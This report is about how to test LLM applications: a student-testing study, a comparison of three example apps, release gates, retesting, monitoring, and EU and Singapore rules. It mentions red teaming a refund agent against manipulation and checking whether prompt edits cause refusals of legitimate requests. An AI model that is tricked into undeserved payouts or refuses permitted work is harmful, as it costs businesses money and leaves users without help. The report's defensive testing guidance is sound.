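*Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) examines how 21 student teams tested applications they had built around an LLM, such as meal planners, film recommenders and a digital wardrobe. All the projects came from one third-year university course, and the evidence is 99 reports that individual students wrote about their team's testing.

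The most common approach was exploratory testing, in which students tried different inputs by hand with a goal in mind. Ad hoc testing, with no plan or record, was second. Fewer teams used scripted test cases or automated unit tests, and fewer still used automated integration tests. Most teams combined several approaches. The paper ranks the methods without giving counts, so it is unclear how large the gaps between them are.

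Students often couldn't tell whether an output was wrong or merely unexpected. Many errors occurred because the software couldn't process the model's output, so Magalhaes and colleagues recommend checking that each response is complete and correctly formatted before passing it on. One student described rewording a request many times until the results were consistent and correct. This is a reasonable way to improve a prompt, but it shows only that the prompt works on the examples used to write it.

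The students were all at a single institution, and Magalhaes and colleagues don't claim that the results generalise to professionals. The course also taught and graded testing, which may have encouraged students to test more, or to describe their testing more favourably. ChatGPT made the first selection of passages from the reports, although two researchers checked them.

The study still shows the kind of manual testing that Hasan and colleagues' count of unit tests would have missed. The weakness of manual testing is that nobody can repeat it after the next update unless someone wrote it down.

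### Three applications compared

The table applies the arguments to a public website that writes poems for greeting cards, an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy, and the retailer's refund agent. The volumes are invented.

| | Poem writer | Staff policy assistant | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 200,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures a month at a rate of 0.1% | 200 | 10 | 20 |
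| Typical failure | A poem that insults its recipient | A wrong answer about parental leave | A wrong payment of up to $100 |
| Output tests | Light: 50 requests, many of them for offensive verses, because factual errors hardly matter | Thorough: 200 real questions, because employees make plans based on the answers | Thorough: 200 policy questions and 30 simulated refunds, because the agent pays out money |
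| Benchmarks | AILuminate's public prompts, because the harms match | A small safety sample only, because no public set contains the company's policies | AILuminate and PINT, because anybody can become a customer |
| Component tests | Only if outputs fail, because there are few parts | Search and access control, because some documents are confidential | Refund tool, access control, search and filters, because replies can hide wrong actions |
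| Red teaming | One afternoon, because pranksters will try the site | Half a day, with a tester posing as an employee who wants a colleague's salary | About a week, because a successful trick earns money |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the poem writer's 200,000 conversations a month produce 200 failures. It has by far the most failures but needs the least testing, because most of them only make someone spend a minute trying again. One wrong answer about parental leave could cost an employee weeks of pay. If the refund agent had as many conversations as the poem writer, its 200 failures could cost up to $20,000 a month.

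Multiplying the failure rate by the volume of use gives a good estimate of the number of failures only when the failures are accidental. A customer who discovers how to get an undeserved refund will do it again and may tell other people, so the number of successful attacks can rise even though the application hasn't changed.

A team that can't run the full programme can start with a well-chosen subset and extend it if the results are poor. To limit repeat runs, IMDA suggests running the full set once and then repeating only some of it, such as the prompts that produced borderline replies. This is sensible for ordinary questions, but for hard gates the retailer should also repeat the prompts that clearly passed.

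### When another test is worth less than a repair

Another test is worth running if a plausible result would change what the team does. Often the team already knows enough to act, and more testing only measures the problem more precisely.

Suppose the refund agent states a wrong amount in 0.1% of its replies, and a developer thinks a new system prompt will halve that. The retailer would need about 47,000 independent cases for each prompt to have an 80% chance of confirming such an improvement. The retailer would do better to have code compare the amount in every reply with the payment record and correct any mismatch before the customer sees it. The check might take a day to build and would work with any prompt.

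Human checks suit decisions that are few and serious. If the agent makes 300 refunds a month above $50 and a clerk spends two minutes on each, the reviews take ten hours a month. The clerk may also catch mistakes that no tester thought of. Reviewing all 20,000 conversations at the same pace would take 667 hours, and the clerk would stop reading carefully long before finishing.

The third option is to narrow the product. Suppose the staff assistant answers 30% of visa questions wrongly because the company's documents contradict one another. If employees ask 200 visa questions a month, sending those questions to the personnel department instead prevents about 60 wrong answers. The company can let the assistant answer visa questions again after resolving the contradictions.

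### The release decision

The team first compares each result with its pass mark. IMDA treats this comparison as only an initial indication and asks developers to break the scores down and read the failures.

Suppose the refund agent answers 197 of 200 policy questions correctly. That is 98.5%, just above the 98% mark, with the usual uncertainty around the score. The three failures turn out to be very different:

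- The model judge marked a correct answer as wrong. The team corrects the score and checks whether the judge has made the same mistake elsewhere.
- The assistant gave the wrong opening hours for the telephone line. The retailer corrects the page and can release the assistant.
- The assistant told a customer that a recalled heater was safe to use. This breaks the hard gate on dangerous product advice, so the retailer can't release this version whatever its average.

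For the heater, the retailer could add the recall list to the documents and retest with new questions about other recalled products. It could also release sooner by passing every question about recalls to staff. It shouldn't simply add a sentence about that heater to the system prompt, because the next recall would cause the same failure.

Somebody has to approve the release, preferably a person who didn't build the product and will be accountable for the consequences. The approval record should state which versions the team tested, which failures remain and why the retailer accepts them, because a customer harmed by a known fault will reasonably ask about it later.

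The retailer can also release in stages. If 5% of customers get the assistant at first, it will handle about 1,000 conversations in a month, enough to expose common problems while staff can still deal with them. A failure that affects 0.1% of conversations would occur about once a month on average and could easily go unnoticed.

### When to retest

Test results describe one version of an application at one time. IMDA recommends retesting after significant changes, in response to user feedback, and on a regular schedule. The table shows how this applies to the retailer.

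| Occasion | What to rerun | What the team could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| A new base model or model version | Everything, including past red-team finds | The model judge may grade the new model's replies less accurately |
| An edited system prompt | The full output set | The edit may cause refusals of legitimate requests |
| Changed documents | Questions about the changed pages and a sample of the rest | The expected answers may also need changing |
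| A new or changed tool | The tool's unit tests, the simulated refunds and related attacks | The tool may give the agent access to more records |
| A customer's report | The reported case and several variants | The report may reveal a subject that the test set lacks |
| A scheduled review | A small sample and all the hard gates | Customers may have started asking about different things |

Outdated test cases can make a good update look bad. If the retailer shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, an assistant that uses the new policy will fail every old test question about the returns period. Someone under pressure might then change the assistant back to giving the old, now incorrect answer.

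How often an application has scheduled reviews should depend on how quickly its subject changes. Clinical guidance needs frequent reviews, while the poem-writing application could go a year without one.

A supplier may also update the model while the application's own code stays the same. The retailer can reduce this risk by using a fixed model version where the supplier offers one. It can also run 50 cases every night and raise an alarm if three or more fail. If the cases fail independently and accuracy falls from 98% to 88%, the alarm has about a 95% chance of going off that night. It would catch a fall to 96% only about a third of the time, and it would go off on about 8% of nights when nothing had changed. A nightly check is therefore good for detecting a sudden breakdown, but it can't replace the full set.

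### What live monitoring adds

Before release, the team has to guess what customers will ask and how often. Monitoring shows what they do ask, at volumes that few tests can match. In 20,000 conversations a month, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time will appear about twice. A test with 200 cases has a 2% chance of including it.

Finding those two conversations is harder. If staff read 200 random conversations a month, they have only about an 18% chance of seeing even a failure ten times as common. Code can check every conversation, but only for signs someone has defined, such as repeated refund requests on one order or a sudden rise in refusals. Complaints also help, though customers are much more likely to report a wrongly refused refund than a refund they received but weren't owed.

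Ma and colleagues recommend a closed loop, in which the results of tests before release are used to improve monitoring afterwards, and vice versa. At the retailer, staff could turn each confirmed failure into a test case and adjust the mix of topics in the test set to match that of real questions.

Monitoring can also limit damage if it can stop the application. The payment software could suspend automatic refunds when the day's total reaches three times the usual amount, and pass requests to staff until someone has read the logs. Without such a mechanism, the retailer learns about a failure only after it has affected a customer. Logs also contain addresses and other personal details, so the retailer has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

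### Legal duties to test in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will require developers to test high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists one group of these systems, which includes tools for hiring people, detecting exam fraud and predicting crime. Annex I covers another group, AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers must test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The metrics and thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the article gives no figures, so developers have to choose and justify their own. Tests may include trials in real-world conditions.

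These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its preamble lists late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendments also revised the rules on monitoring after release. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that most of the Act's other rules, including those on transparency, have applied since August 2026.

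A hiring tool already on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The exemption favours companies that release early and then change little, which is awkward for software that needs regular repairs. A company that relies on the exemption should record what each update changes.

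The refund agent and the staff policy assistant are probably not high-risk, but the staff assistant probably would be if the company extended it to rank job applicants.

A prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026 gives some other developers a reason to test. It covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It can apply even to unintended output, if that output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, adequate safeguards must demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and a developer can hardly show this without tests. If the poem writer started illustrating its cards with pictures of real people, its owner would need evidence that its safeguards meet this standard. The owner should take legal advice before testing for child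 abuse material, because the exception for red teaming depends on national law.

### Accredited testers in Singapore

IMDA's kits are voluntary. A company that wants an outside test may struggle to tell a competent tester from a poor one. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the 2025 pilot asked for accredited testers. They also wanted common standards, so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system.

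The AI Verify Foundation has since launched an accreditation programme. AsiaOne reported on 14 October 2026 that the first five accredited firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AIDX, Resaro and Vulcan had all tested applications in the pilot.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes a scheme in which assessors check a firm's testing services against guidance such as the Starter Kit and review its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and covers only the kinds of testing in which the firm has shown competence.

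A test by an accredited firm doesn't guarantee that an application is safe. The Foundation warns that an assessment doesn't cover later changes or the risks of connecting the application to other companies' systems. Those connections matter a lot for a refund agent, so the retailer should ask whether a firm's accreditation covers agents and whether the test will include the payment service.

Accreditation also doesn't show that two firms would reach the same result. Before choosing a firm, a buyer could partly check this by having both grade the same 50 recorded replies.

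Cost remains a problem for small companies. After the pilot, Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained that testing was costly and complex for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets. Free accreditation saves the testing firms money, but it doesn't necessarily make a test cheaper for a small company.
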